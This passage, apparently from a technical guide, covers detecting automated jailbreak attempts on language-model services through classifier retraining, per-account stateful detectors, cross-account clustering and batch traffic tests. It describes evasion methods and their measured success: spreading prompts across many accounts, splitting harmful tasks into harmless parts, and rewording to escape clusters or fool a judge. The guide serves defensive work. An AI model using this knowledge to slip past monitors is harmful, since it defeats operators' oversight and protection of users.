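In a related method, Mistral paired the same harmful text with two similar questions, one with the answer "yes" and the other "no", so the model had to compare the text with the question. Mistral also varied the layout of conversations, because a classifier can learn to associate a label with a particular layout.

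Developers can also make the classifier identify a prompt's style and purpose separately. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes a classifier that predicts whether a prompt is harmful, what its goal is, and what framing disguises that goal. This should make errors easier to diagnose, since a developer can see whether the classifier misread the goal or reacted only to the framing.

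### The retraining cycle

Bolloju's team began with almost no labelled attacks, so it generated harmful prompts for a range of goals and framings and used an automated judge to check the labels. After release, real attacks arrived too rarely and unpredictably to keep the classifier up to date. The team now runs attacking agents against the live classifier and retrains it on what they find. An operator with its own attacker model could use a similar cycle:

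1. Generate attacks that cover many combinations of goal and style, and send them to the classifier.
2. Collect the prompts that got through, and verify that each still pursues its goal.
3. Add harmless prompts that the classifier wrongly blocked, along with new ones that resemble the attacks.
4. Retrain the classifier on the old and new examples together.
5. Release the new version only if recall holds and false positives stay within a set limit.

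The attacks need to come from several sources, because a single fully trained attacker produces only a narrow range of prompts. Saving some partly trained versions of the attacker helps, since their prompts can be more varied.

Verification may take the most work. Bolloju warns that attacking agents produce many false findings, and at high volume someone has to sort them. If harmless prompts are labeled "attack" in the training data, the next version of the classifier will block more harmless prompts. People can't read every prompt, but they can check a random sample from each batch and reject the batch if too many labels are wrong.

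The release test has to check for both missed violations and false flags, as Mistral's results illustrate. The company tested versions of Shieldstral on fine-grained policies, using negative examples that broke a closely related rule instead of the one being tested. A model trained on public data caught 46.0% of violations, and 90.8% of its flags were correct. Adding generated examples to the training data raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 75.9%.

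The model without safety training flagged nothing and was right 37.8% of the time, so about 37.8% of the examples in this test were negatives. That share implies that the false positive rate rose from roughly 9% to about 50% in the new version. These were not ordinary harmless prompts, so the rate in normal traffic would be much lower. F1 still rose from 61.1% to 84.4%, so a release test based on F1 alone would have approved the new version.

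Mistral corrected most of this by blending that model's weights with those of the earlier version and a general instruction-following model. Recall fell to 85.7%, precision rose to 92.0%, and the estimated false positive rate dropped to about 13%. Blending is worth trying when retraining makes a classifier flag too many harmless prompts, since it needs no new data.

The test sets must be large enough to show a change. If the classifier flags none of 3,000 representative harmless prompts, the operator can be 95% confident that the false positive rate is below about 0.1%. With 100 attacks per family, a measured recall of 95% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so a small decline would go unnoticed. The operator should still check recall for each family separately, because the average can stay level while recall on one family falls sharply.

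Each round also leaves fewer prompts for testing, because once the developer trains the classifier on the prompts that got through, they can't be used to measure how it handles new ones. The developer should therefore reserve at least one attacker model for testing and never train the classifier on its prompts.

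## Detecting repeated attempts within one session or account

Even a good classifier lets some variants of an adversarial prompt through, and an attacker needs only one that works. But an attacker searching for one also sends many prompts that fail. A stateful detector uses these failed prompts, which stay in the account's log, as evidence of an attack.

### The traces of a search

When an attacker searches for a prompt that works, the pattern is visible only across several prompts. In the code-word log, the attacker reworded its request after a refusal and kept the wording that got a partial answer. An attacker model also sends its revisions faster than a person could type them.

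The operator has to group prompts by account as well as by conversation, because attackers like PAIR open a new conversation for each attempt. Li and colleagues call an attack "shared-state" if it pursues several lines of attack towards one target and passes information between them.

Traces that harmless users seldom leave are the strongest evidence:

| Trace | Strength | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
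| Several requests for the same refused thing, each framed differently | Strong | A user who thinks the refusal was a mistake, though most would probably give up after a few tries |
| A disguise that appears only after a plain request has failed | Strong | Few |
| A return to wording that earned a partial answer | Moderate | Ordinary follow-up questions |
| Long shared passages with one part changed | Weak | Templates and test scripts |
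| Machine pace | Weak | Almost any program that calls an API |
| A large number of prompts | Weak | Heavy use |

A developer who tries thirty wordings of a product description leaves only the weak traces, because the target refuses none of them.

This ranking is a judgement, and some detectors weigh the traces differently. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) describes a session score computed by matching each turn against fixed text patterns. By default, an attempt to change the model's role has a weight of 0.5, escalating probes 0.3, and repeated resampling 0.2, the lowest of the five categories. The low weight for repetition makes sense in a chat service, where people often ask for another answer, but it is probably too low for detecting an attacker like PAIR, which repeats and revises by design.

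The simplest way to use the history is to give a classifier the user's earlier prompts along with the new one. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests this with a detector called JDPI, which flags a conversation if any turn looks like a jailbreak. When JDPI read each turn alone, it flagged 51.2% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of attacks. Including the history reduced these rates to 22.0% and 4.2%, but flagging 22% of harmless conversations is still far too many for automatic blocking. Judging from the percentages, the test used only 224 conversations, 82 of them harmless.

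### Origins in image classification

A classifier that reads one conversation can't connect attempts made in separate ones. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed comparing each query with everything the same account had sent recently. They were defending an image classifier against attackers who look for a tiny change to a picture that makes the classifier mislabel it. Without access to the classifier's weights, such an attacker has to send thousands of nearly identical pictures. The defence works as follows:

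1. An encoder turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists.
2. The detector finds the 50 most similar pictures in the account's history and computes their average distance from the new one.
3. If the average is below a threshold, the detector reports an attack and clears the history, and the operator can close the account.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order. They then ran two known attacks. One needed an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, and the other needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both averaged one detection per 51 queries, the earliest possible for a method that requires 50 earlier pictures. The attacks still succeeded, but an attacker would have needed hundreds or thousands of accounts.

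Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found that attackers who adapted to four defences of this kind, including the 2019 one, could raise their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive theoretical upper bounds on how often such detectors can catch attacks, and analyse how catching more of them raises the false positive rate.

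The method doesn't transfer directly to language models. PAIR often succeeds in far fewer than 50 requests, so a detector that needs 50 earlier queries would often start too late. Two prompts with the same goal may also share no words, so the encoder has to compare meanings. The 2019 defence also can't detect attacks prepared offline, and any detector that waits for a series of queries has the same problem with attacker models trained beforehand.

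In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models. They study attackers who split a dangerous task into small, harmless-looking questions, and they consider stateful defences a promising countermeasure.

### AdvGuard

Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, present AdvGuard, which protects an application's system prompt from users who try to extract it. AdvGuard reads only the user's prompts, one session at a time, and makes each decision before the target sees the prompt:

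1. A small classifier scores the prompt between 0 and 1 for signs of extraction. AdvGuard blocks it if the score is above 0.8.
2. An encoder compares the prompt with earlier ones in the session. AdvGuard links it to the most similar one if their similarity exceeds a threshold.
3. Prompts connected by links form a group, whose score is the sum of the similarities along its links. Three links of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 give a score of 2.4.
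4. Once a group contains 30 prompts, a statistical test checks whether its score is unusually high compared with those of other groups.
5. If it is, a neural network examines the pattern of links and decides whether the group is an attack. If so, AdvGuard refuses all further prompts in the session.

The last step helps because people also send long runs of similar prompts, for example when they edit an essay. The group score can't distinguish a chain, where each prompt resembles the one before, from a star, where every prompt resembles the same original. The network can learn which patterns tend to occur in attacks, although neither shape proves an attack.

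To set the similarity threshold, the researchers measured how similar each of 10,000 harmless prompts was to its second-closest neighbour. They put the threshold at the 80th percentile of these similarities, so about a fifth of the prompts had a second neighbour close enough to link to. Linking each prompt to its three closest neighbours instead of one raised the false positive rate on a set of maths questions from 3.4% to 16.4%.

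#### Time to detection

Nayan and colleagues use "time to detect" for both the number of prompts AdvGuard sees before it acts and the 10-prompt interval between its checks on a group. The group check can't act until 30 linked prompts have arrived, and until then AdvGuard relies on its single-prompt classifier. TAP's searches against GPT-4 averaged fewer than 30 prompts, so many would end before the group check began.

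An earlier check makes more mistakes, as one of their tests shows:

| Linked prompts before the first check | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.2% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 2.8% |
| 15 | 71.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 97.0% | 0.4% |
| 30 | 98.0% | 0.0% |

Starting at 20 prompts would have lowered recall by about one percentage point, which looks like a good trade for detecting the attacker ten prompts sooner.

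#### Results

Nayan and colleagues tested AdvGuard by mixing prompts from four extraction attacks into harmless traffic, with nine harmless prompts for each adversarial one. AdvGuard caught between 91.1% and 100% of the adversarial prompts and flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. LeakAgent is the most relevant of the four attacks because it uses an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning. AdvGuard caught at least 94% of LeakAgent's prompts. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard 2, two classifiers that judge each prompt alone, caught about 72% and 35% of them.

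In another test, two attacks that could react to AdvGuard's refusals recovered the exact system prompt at most 1% of the time, compared with 73% to 95% without a defence. PromptKeeper, which checks the target's responses for leaks, did about as well, but it needs access that AdvGuard doesn't.

Most of the gain came from grouping the prompts. In a separate test, the single-prompt classifier caught 69% of attacks, and adding the group score raised this to 100%. The neural network helped by reducing false positives, from 6.7% to 3.2% on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

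The test conditions probably favoured AdvGuard. Each stream contained thousands of prompts, a tenth of them adversarial, so one session could contain hundreds of attack prompts, enough to form very large groups. A real search may use fewer than 50 prompts. A false positive rate of 3% per prompt is also high for a system that can close a whole session.

#### How far it carries over to jailbreaks

AdvGuard's threat model excludes general jailbreak detection, but Nayan and colleagues report one test on 1,050 queries from a jailbreak collection. AdvGuard caught 93.65% of the jailbreaks and flagged 10.11% of harmless prompts. LLM Guard caught the same share of jailbreaks and flagged 12.70% of harmless prompts. They also report that Prompt Guard flagged 99% of harmless prompts and only 11% of jailbreaks, which looks like an error.

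If a classifier without any memory catches just as many jailbreaks, the links between prompts probably added little to recall in this test. The reason may be that jailbreaks vary more than attempts to extract a system prompt, which all seek the same kind of thing and so resemble each other. Jailbreaks can seek anything the target refuses, and changing the disguise can make two attempts at the same goal look very different. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that AdvGuard may be less sensitive to heavily disguised or varied prompts.

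The approach could still work against an attacker that makes dozens of requests towards one goal, especially if the encoder reads decoded text. An operator would have to test this on complete attack logs with the prompts in their original order, because a shuffled collection of jailbreaks doesn't show whether a detector can recognise an attacker's repeated attempts.

### What several flags add

An operator can get much of the benefit without a graph, simply by counting how often the prompt classifier flags each account. Suppose the classifier flags each prompt with probability p, independently of the others. The probability of at least three flags in n prompts is

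P = 1 − Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), for i = 0, 1, 2

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i prompts get flags. For an account that sends 20 prompts:

| Account | Share of prompts flagged | At least one flag | At least three flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1% | 18% | 0.1% |
| Attacker with well-disguised prompts | 5% | 64% | 7.5% |
| Attacker with fairly well-disguised prompts | 20% | 99% | 79% |
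| Attacker with poorly disguised prompts | 50% | over 99.9% | 99.98% |

Acting on a single flag would affect nearly one in five harmless accounts, while waiting for three flags would affect one in a thousand. The three-flag rule still catches almost every attacker whose prompts the classifier flags half the time, but it misses most attackers with a 5% flag rate, which is five times the rate for harmless accounts.

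In experiments, the usefulness of running totals also depended on the underlying detector. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, planted several mild instructions in the material an agent was working with, each too weak to trigger an alarm. Adding up the scores helped on tasks that involved copying a code repository, where the detector scored the planted instructions slightly higher. On those tasks, it raised the score of a randomly chosen attack more than that of a randomly chosen harmless insertion about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On other tasks, the detector scored attacks and harmless actions alike, so adding up the scores didn't help. The 71% is very uncertain because it comes from only four attacks and six harmless cases, but the explanation that totals help only when the detector already scores attacks slightly higher is convincing.

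### Adding evidence one prompt at a time

A three-flag threshold ignores how close together the flags are. It also needs a time limit, because a harmless account that sends enough prompts will eventually collect three flags. A sequential likelihood-ratio test avoids both problems. After each prompt, it calculates how much more likely the classifier's verdict would be if the account belonged to an attacker than if it were harmless.

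With the rates of 50% for attackers and 1% for harmless users, the scores are:

- Flag: ln(0.50 / 0.01) = +3.9
- Pass: ln(0.50 / 0.99) = −0.7

The detector adds these scores as the prompts arrive and, like CPD Online, keeps the sum at or above zero. An alarm set at 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, goes off when the recent verdicts would be about 1,000 times more likely from an attacker than from a harmless user.

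Two flags in a row bring the sum to 7.8 and trigger the alarm. So do two flags with one pass between them:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Pass | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| Sum | 0 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

With two passes between the flags, the sum would reach only about 6.5, and the detector would wait for more evidence. The two rules compare as follows:

| Measure | Three flags | Running sum |
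|---|---|---|
| Harmless account: alarm within 20 prompts | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Attacker flagged 5% of the time: alarm within 20 prompts | 7.5% | 9% |
| Attacker flagged 50% of the time: alarm within 20 prompts | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| Attacker flagged 50% of the time: average prompts until alarm | 6 | 4.5 |

The running sum's main advantage is speed, but the trade-off is more false alarms. A harmless user would trigger it about once in 5,000 prompts.

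The test doesn't solve the problem of well-disguised prompts. For an attacker flagged 5% of the time, the sum falls by about 0.5 per prompt on average, so it keeps returning to zero. The operator could set the test for this attacker instead. A flag would then add 1.6 and a pass would subtract 0.04, but the alarm would take around 170 prompts on average to trigger, far more than most searches need.

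*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tests a sequential monitor of this type on six open models, using jailbreaks split over four turns. In theory, the monitor detects an attack about as quickly as possible for a given false alarm rate, but only if its scores tend to fall in harmless conversations and rise during an attack. Splitting the requests made the individual turns look harmless, and the monitor missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks. The attacks came from public sources and weren't designed to evade the monitor.

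### Why flags are not independent

All of these probabilities assume that flags are independent, but in real accounts they are correlated. A crime novelist asks about poisons and break-ins every day, and a security researcher pastes in jailbreaks to discuss them. The classifier repeatedly flags each user's prompts for the same reason.

Suppose 2% of harmless accounts belong to novelists and researchers like these, and the classifier flags 30% of their prompts. It flags about 0.4% of everyone else's, so the overall rate is still 1%. In 20 prompts, 96% of the novelists and researchers will get three or more flags. About 1.9% of all harmless accounts will then reach three flags, roughly 19 times the figure calculated under independence. The running sum has the same weakness.

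Flags on an attacker's prompts are also correlated, because an attacker model that finds a style the classifier misses will keep using it. Suppose the classifier flags 95% of prompts from half of the attackers and 5% of prompts from the other half. The average flag rate is still 50%, but the three-flag rule catches only about 54% of attackers within 20 prompts, instead of the 99.98% it would catch if flags were independent.

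Operators should therefore measure false alarms on whole accounts, rather than calculate them from the rate per prompt, and measure them separately for users whose work resembles an attack. When *Gandalf the Red* (2025) evaluates a defence that acts after a set number of blocked prompts, it estimates false positives separately for basic and borderline users. It uses data from a game where players try to get a password out of a model.

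If a faulty program sends the same flagged prompt 20 times, the operator learns little more than from the first copy. Counting near-identical prompts as one flag keeps repeats from inflating the flag total, but it also discards evidence of an attacker that changes only a phrase. A reasonable compromise is to count them once in the total and use the similarity detector to assess the repetition.

A novelist's flagged prompts usually move from one scene to the next, while an attacker keeps returning to one refused request. A detector should therefore give more weight to flagged prompts that follow refusals and pursue the same goal than to flagged prompts scattered over many subjects. A security researcher testing a jailbreak will still look like an attacker, because the behaviour is the same.

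### What storing prompts costs

A stateful detector has to store users' prompts, including questions about their health, money or legal troubles. Comparing prompts across an account also links conversations that the user may have wanted to keep separate. Chen and colleagues warned in 2019 that storing queries for longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Their detector stores the encoder's output instead of the original images, and a text detector can likewise store encoded prompts instead of the original text.

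This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because an encoding that can be used to tell that two prompts concern the same subject must contain some information about that subject. Operators should protect stored encodings as they would protect the prompts.

A time limit helps more. AdvGuard clears its graph at a fixed interval, such as every 24 hours, and keeps only the 20 highest-risk groups in memory. Nayan and colleagues accept that this gives slow attackers some chance to avoid detection, but a fast search fits easily within a day.

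Keeping less history can improve accuracy. In the red-teaming exercise described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, ambiguous examples that stayed in memory too long caused many false positives. Within a single conversation, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as the history grew to a few thousand tokens, but adding more didn't help.

An operator could keep encodings, scores and refusals for a day, and the full text only of prompts that contributed to an alarm. But a reviewer would then not see the harmless prompts around them, which a novelist may need to show that the questions were for a book.

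## Detecting an attacker who spreads attempts across accounts

An account's history helps detect an attack only if that account sends enough of the attack's prompts. Under the three-flag rule, an attacker that sends two prompts from each account never triggers an alarm, and 45 accounts would be enough to send the 90 requests that PAIR could use per goal. The attacker model keeps its own record of what worked, so it can change accounts without losing progress.

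The operator can instead compare each prompt with all recent prompts from every account. It can also test whether traffic as a whole has changed, without working out which prompts belong together.

### Matching near-copies

People defending image classifiers met this problem first. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who opens a new account whenever the 2019 defence by Chen and colleagues closes one. The attack took 328 queries, and the classifier answered 322 of them. An attacker who knew that the defence needed about 50 queries to detect an attack could have avoided detection completely by sending 30 from each account.

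Pooling all accounts into one history would close this gap, but the 2019 method slows down as the history grows. With a million small images stored, the check took about 240 times as long as classifying the image.

Blacklight compares compact fingerprints instead. It computes them with one-way hashes, so recovering an image from its fingerprint is impractical. Nearly identical images have largely overlapping fingerprints, so the operator rejects any query whose fingerprint overlaps enough with an earlier one from any account. Blacklight detected seven of eight attacks within two to nine queries and the eighth within 50 on average. None of the attacks succeeded when detected queries were rejected. The operator clears the stored fingerprints every day or two to limit storage.

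Fingerprinting works on image attacks because they change the picture only slightly between queries. An attacker model's prompts differ more from one another, so text fingerprints would catch only the closest copies.

### Grouping prompts by meaning

A detector that compares meanings across all accounts has to do so while users wait. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* describes a monitor that handles each request in four steps:

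1. A standard monitor reads the request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score.
2. An encoder turns this text into an embedding, and the monitor looks for the closest existing cluster. If none is close enough, the request starts a new one.
3. The cluster stores the request if it is suspicious enough and not a duplicate.
4. If the request looks suspicious, or the cluster has collected enough evidence from other sessions, a language model reads the evidence together and decides whether to refuse.

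The monitor compares each request with cluster centres rather than with every earlier prompt, and it rarely runs the last step, so about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with a standard monitor.

To test the monitor, the researchers split cyberattacks over several accounts and hid them in harmless traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% at a similar false positive rate. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the monitor caught 66% and the standard monitor caught 55%, both at a false positive rate of 1.47%.

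That rate is too high for automatic blocking. In a stream with 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, the monitor would wrongly refuse about 400 of the harmless ones. In the reported results, the monitor's advantage also narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. A commercial service probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

These tests concern tasks split into parts, but the red-teaming of the same monitor is the closest evidence on an attacker that resends variants from new accounts. The monitor flagged jailbreaks more often as related activity built up in other sessions. The red-teamers could scatter an attack over several clusters by renaming files or changing vocabulary, so the researchers began comparing each request with a set of related clusters. An attacker model can easily vary its vocabulary, so this weakness is probably more serious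 when the attacker is a model than when it is a person.

Some red-teamers also planted fake approvals in their prompts to mislead the language model in the last step. The monitor caught this in 82% of 644 sessions.

### Requests that share only a purpose

An attacker can split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions instead of resending variants of a request that the target should refuse. The target would normally answer each of these questions. Two of them may also concern quite different subjects, in which case an ordinary encoder places them far apart.

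Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained an encoder to place such parts close together. Each training group contains the parts of one harmful task along with the original, undivided request. For a harmful text i, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σ_p log[ exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i · z_j / τ) ]

Here z_i is the embedding of text i, and a larger product z_i · z_p means that texts i and p are more alike. The first sum runs over P(i), the other texts in the same group, and the second over every other text in the training batch. The constant τ controls how strongly the closest texts count. The loss falls as a text's embedding moves towards those of its own group and away from the rest.

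Harmless texts appear only in the second sum, so training pushes them away from the harmful groups but never pulls them towards each other. When the researchers also pulled related harmless texts together, detection became much worse. It also got worse when they left out the undivided request, which gives parts with little in common a shared point to cluster around.

The dataset contains more than 3.62 million requests, including 603,842 standalone harmless requests and the parts of 250,625 harmless tasks and 8,681 harmful ones. The same three models split both kinds of task, so the encoder couldn't use a model's writing style to tell them apart. The researchers kept a harmful task only if every part passed as safe and the combined answer got the highest rating for harm. They put all parts of a task in the same set, whether training, validation or test.

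In use, TwinGate stores two embeddings and a verdict for every request in one shared index, and it ignores account information. It checks a new request in two stages:

1. An ordinary encoder looks for a near-copy in the index. If it finds one, TwinGate repeats the earlier verdict.
2. Otherwise, the specially trained encoder looks for the earlier request with the most similar purpose. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, TwinGate blocks the new request.

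The first part of a new task normally passes because nothing in the index matches it. In tests, TwinGate blocked at least one part of about 77% of harmful tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. In one of these tests, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Requiring two matches instead of one lowered the detection rate to 73%, and requiring three lowered it to 51%. A competing method that checked a fixed window of recent requests flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

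TwinGate also cut a live attacker's success rate from about 99% to 9%. The attacker split tasks into parts and tried again after failures, but its failed attempts entered the index and made later ones easier to match, which partly explains the drop. Paraphrasing every part raised the rate to 16%.

#### What the shared index costs

TwinGate runs on one server with four A100 graphics processors and handles about 1,700 requests a second, 99% of them in under 300 milliseconds. One 40 GB processor can hold the embeddings of about 6 million requests. At full speed, the index would fill up in about an hour (6,000,000 / 1,700 ≈ 3,500 seconds), and a patient attacker can wait longer than that. TwinGate can merge similar old entries to save space. It still worked well with room for only a quarter of the requests, so the index could cover about four hours at full speed.

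With a false positive rate of 0.2% and 1,700 harmless requests a second, TwinGate could also wrongly block up to 3.4 requests a second, or nearly 300,000 a day. Each block would depend on something another user had asked, so neither the blocked user nor a support worker looking at the account could easily see why it happened.

#### Near-copies of an allowed prompt

Blacklight treats a near-copy as evidence of an attack, but TwinGate gives it the same verdict as the original. Reusing the verdict makes sense for ordinary traffic, where many people send the same prompt, but it could help an attacker that resends variants. In the code-word example, attempt 7 repeats nearly all of attempt 6. If TwinGate had allowed attempt 6, it would probably have allowed attempt 7 without checking its purpose.

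An operator could treat a near-copy of an earlier prompt as suspicious only if the screen had flagged that prompt or the target had refused it. Popular harmless prompts would still pass, but rewordings of a refused request would count as suspicious even when they came from new accounts.

### When nothing links the accounts

TwinGate's lead author, Bowen Sun, also led a less encouraging study, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026). It examined what a detector can achieve if the service can't see any connection between the attacker's accounts.

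Suppose three accounts each request a different part of a harmful task. They may belong to one attacker who combines the answers, or to three strangers who each need one part for ordinary work. If the prompts, times and account data are the same in both cases, a detector has to treat them the same way. Better language understanding doesn't help, because none of this data shows who receives the answers.

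#### The bound for an ideal defender

The study derives a limit for an ideal defender that knows exactly what each request provides. To stop a task, this defender has to block at least one of its parts, and it then also blocks ordinary users who want the same part. The cheapest choice for each task is the part with the fewest harmless requests. If D is the sum of those smallest numbers over all tasks, and B is the expected number of harmless requests the defender blocks, the lowest attack success rate it can guarantee for every task is

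1 − B/D

or zero if B is larger than D. The study's data contain 11,393 harmless requests for parts of 91 tasks, and D is 1,998. Blocking 1% of the harmless requests gives B = 114 and an attack success rate of 94%. To stop every attack, the defender would have to block 17.5% of them.

The limit is looser if ordinary users keep using accounts that the service recognises. The defender can then block a sensitive part only when it comes from a new account. In the most favourable arrangement, this stops every attack while blocking about 0.8% of harmless requests, but only if the attacker tries each part once. If the defender may block 1% of harmless requests, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts per part and 92% with sixteen.

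#### Eight defences compared

Sun and colleagues also tested eight defences that an operator could build. They set the thresholds on separate tasks, aiming to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The table shows results with one attempt per part. "Blocked" is the share of harmless requests for the same parts that the defence blocked.

| Defence | Attack success, similar tasks | Blocked | Attack success, new kinds of task | Blocked |
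|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge with a record of what each request provides | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
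| Matching to known parts | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |

No defence that stayed within both limits brought attack success below 97%. The low figures for new kinds of task came from blocking far too many harmless requests.

Poorly chosen thresholds explain only part of this. Even when the researchers picked the best defence and threshold for the new tasks in hindsight, the attacker succeeded 96.3% of the time if at most 1% of requests for the same parts could be blocked. The success rate fell to 60.3% with a 10% limit, and reached zero only when 65.4% of those requests were blocked. These figures are the best case for the tested defences, because an operator must choose a threshold before seeing the attacks.

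At thresholds that met only the limit on requests for the same parts, TwinGate blocked between 43% and 63% of unrelated traffic, compared with 0.2% in its earlier test. The public version used in the newer test cut off long inputs, which may explain part of the difference. But the difference is too large to rely on the 0.2% figure without measuring the rate on one's own traffic.

#### How far the result applies

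The bound assumes that the attacker can get as many unconnected accounts as it needs and combine the answers outside the service. It also assumes that ordinary users request every part, and that nothing in a request reveals whether its answer will go to the attacker. The defender decides before releasing an answer, using only prompts and account data. The bound doesn't apply to an operator that can reliably link accounts, make new ones expensive, or control how people use the answers.

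The eight measured results are weaker evidence than the bound. The tasks were synthetic programming exercises about cyber security, and models wrote the harmless requests for the same parts, so the percentages don't estimate results in real traffic. Four of the defences used a judge with only 2 billion parameters that read at most 400 characters of each request, while the original clustering monitor used a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini.

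The outlook is better when an attacker rewords a refused request and sends it again. Few ordinary users ask for the same thing, so D is small and blocking the request does little harm. The difficulty is recognising the request after it has been reworded, and better classifiers can help with that. If an attacker instead divides a task into ordinary questions, no classifier can recognise the attack from the text alone.

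### Testing whether traffic has changed

A batch test checks for a change in traffic without matching individual prompts. It can use a two-sample test, which compares two sets of measurements and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. One set comes from earlier traffic that the operator believes was free of attacks, and the other comes from a recent batch.

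*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety*, presented at ICML 2026, applies this idea to a model's hidden states (activations). The test needs only the attack-free reference, not examples of attacks. It is adaptive, meaning it uses the data to find the features on which the batches differ. Its anomaly score is calibrated, so the operator can choose the false alarm rate.

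On a collection of jailbreaks for Llama 3, the test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests and identified the features responsible. The jailbreaks formed two groups, prompts built around a scaffold and direct requests. The two groups' directions in the model's hidden states were almost at right angles, and the same two directions appeared in harmless prompts. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that a single direction governs refusal. It also suggests that a monitor that checks only one such direction could miss a whole group of jailbreaks.

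Beating other two-sample tests doesn't settle how rare an attack can be before the test misses it. That depends mostly on dilution.

#### How dilution hides an attack

Suppose attack prompts differ from harmless ones by 2 standard deviations on one known feature, and make up 1% of traffic. The average over the whole batch then moves by only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02 standard deviations. The average of n prompts varies by chance with a standard error of 1/√n. For the shift to equal three standard errors, the batch needs

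n = (3 / 0.02)² = 22,500 prompts

of which 225 belong to the attack. The required batch grows with the square of the dilution:

| Attack share of traffic | Shift in the average | Prompts needed | Attack prompts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 225 | about 23 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 22,500 | 225 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 2.25 million | 2,250 |
| 0.01% | 0.0002 | 225 million | 22,500 |

Collecting more traffic helps only if the attack continues. A PAIR search that uses all 90 of its requests would produce a shift of three standard errors only if the batch contained at most 3,600 prompts ((2 × 90 / 3)²). A large service may receive that many in a few seconds, so the test won't find a single short search there. It might find one on a small internal tool that receives a few thousand prompts a day.

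These figures are optimistic. If the alarm goes off at three standard errors, a true shift of that size triggers it only about half the time. Catching the 1% attack nine times out of ten would take about 46,000 prompts. The calculation also assumes the operator knows which feature to watch. If the operator watched 4,096 features separately, several would exceed three standard errors by chance in a typical batch. Raising the threshold to five standard errors would keep false alarms rare, but the batch would need 62,500 prompts for the shift to reach it.

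#### Harmless changes in traffic

Many harmless events could cause a shift as small as 0.02 standard deviations. A new customer that supplies 1% of traffic and writes unusual prompts would have the same effect as the attack, and a school holiday might too. Larger batches make this problem worse, because they reduce chance variation but not real differences between weeks.

The operator can choose a reference from the same weekday with the same mix of customers, and can also require a minimum difference before the alarm goes off. Google Research describes a test for privacy breaches that similarly ignores differences below a set budget. In attack detection, such a budget would also hide any attack that caused a smaller shift.

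Testing only the prompts that a classifier flags may work better, because attacks are less diluted there. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of harmless prompts and 20% of attack prompts. If attacks make up 1% of all traffic, they make up about 17% of the flagged prompts. If they still differed from the harmless flagged prompts by 2 standard deviations, about 80 flagged prompts would be enough for a three-standard-error shift. The operator would need roughly 6,700 prompts of traffic to collect those, compared with 22,500 without the classifier. The true reduction is probably smaller, since the harmless prompts that a classifier flags tend to resemble attacks.

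#### Attacks that need many queries

Monitoring batches is most useful against attacks that take a very large number of queries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (UK AI Security Institute, February 2026) reports that a black-box attack on strong classifiers needed about 660,000 queries and raised many flags. The institute used accounts that were exempt from bans. At 100 queries per ordinary account, the same attack would have needed about 6,600 accounts.

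Spreading the queries in this way would hide them from a check of each account's history but not from a batch test. If they made up 1% of traffic and differed by 2 standard deviations, as in the example, the average over the whole period would shift by about 160 standard errors. The operator could then rule out chance and would only have to check for a harmless cause. A simple count of flags across all accounts might be enough to prompt that check.

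## Setting thresholds and responding to a flag

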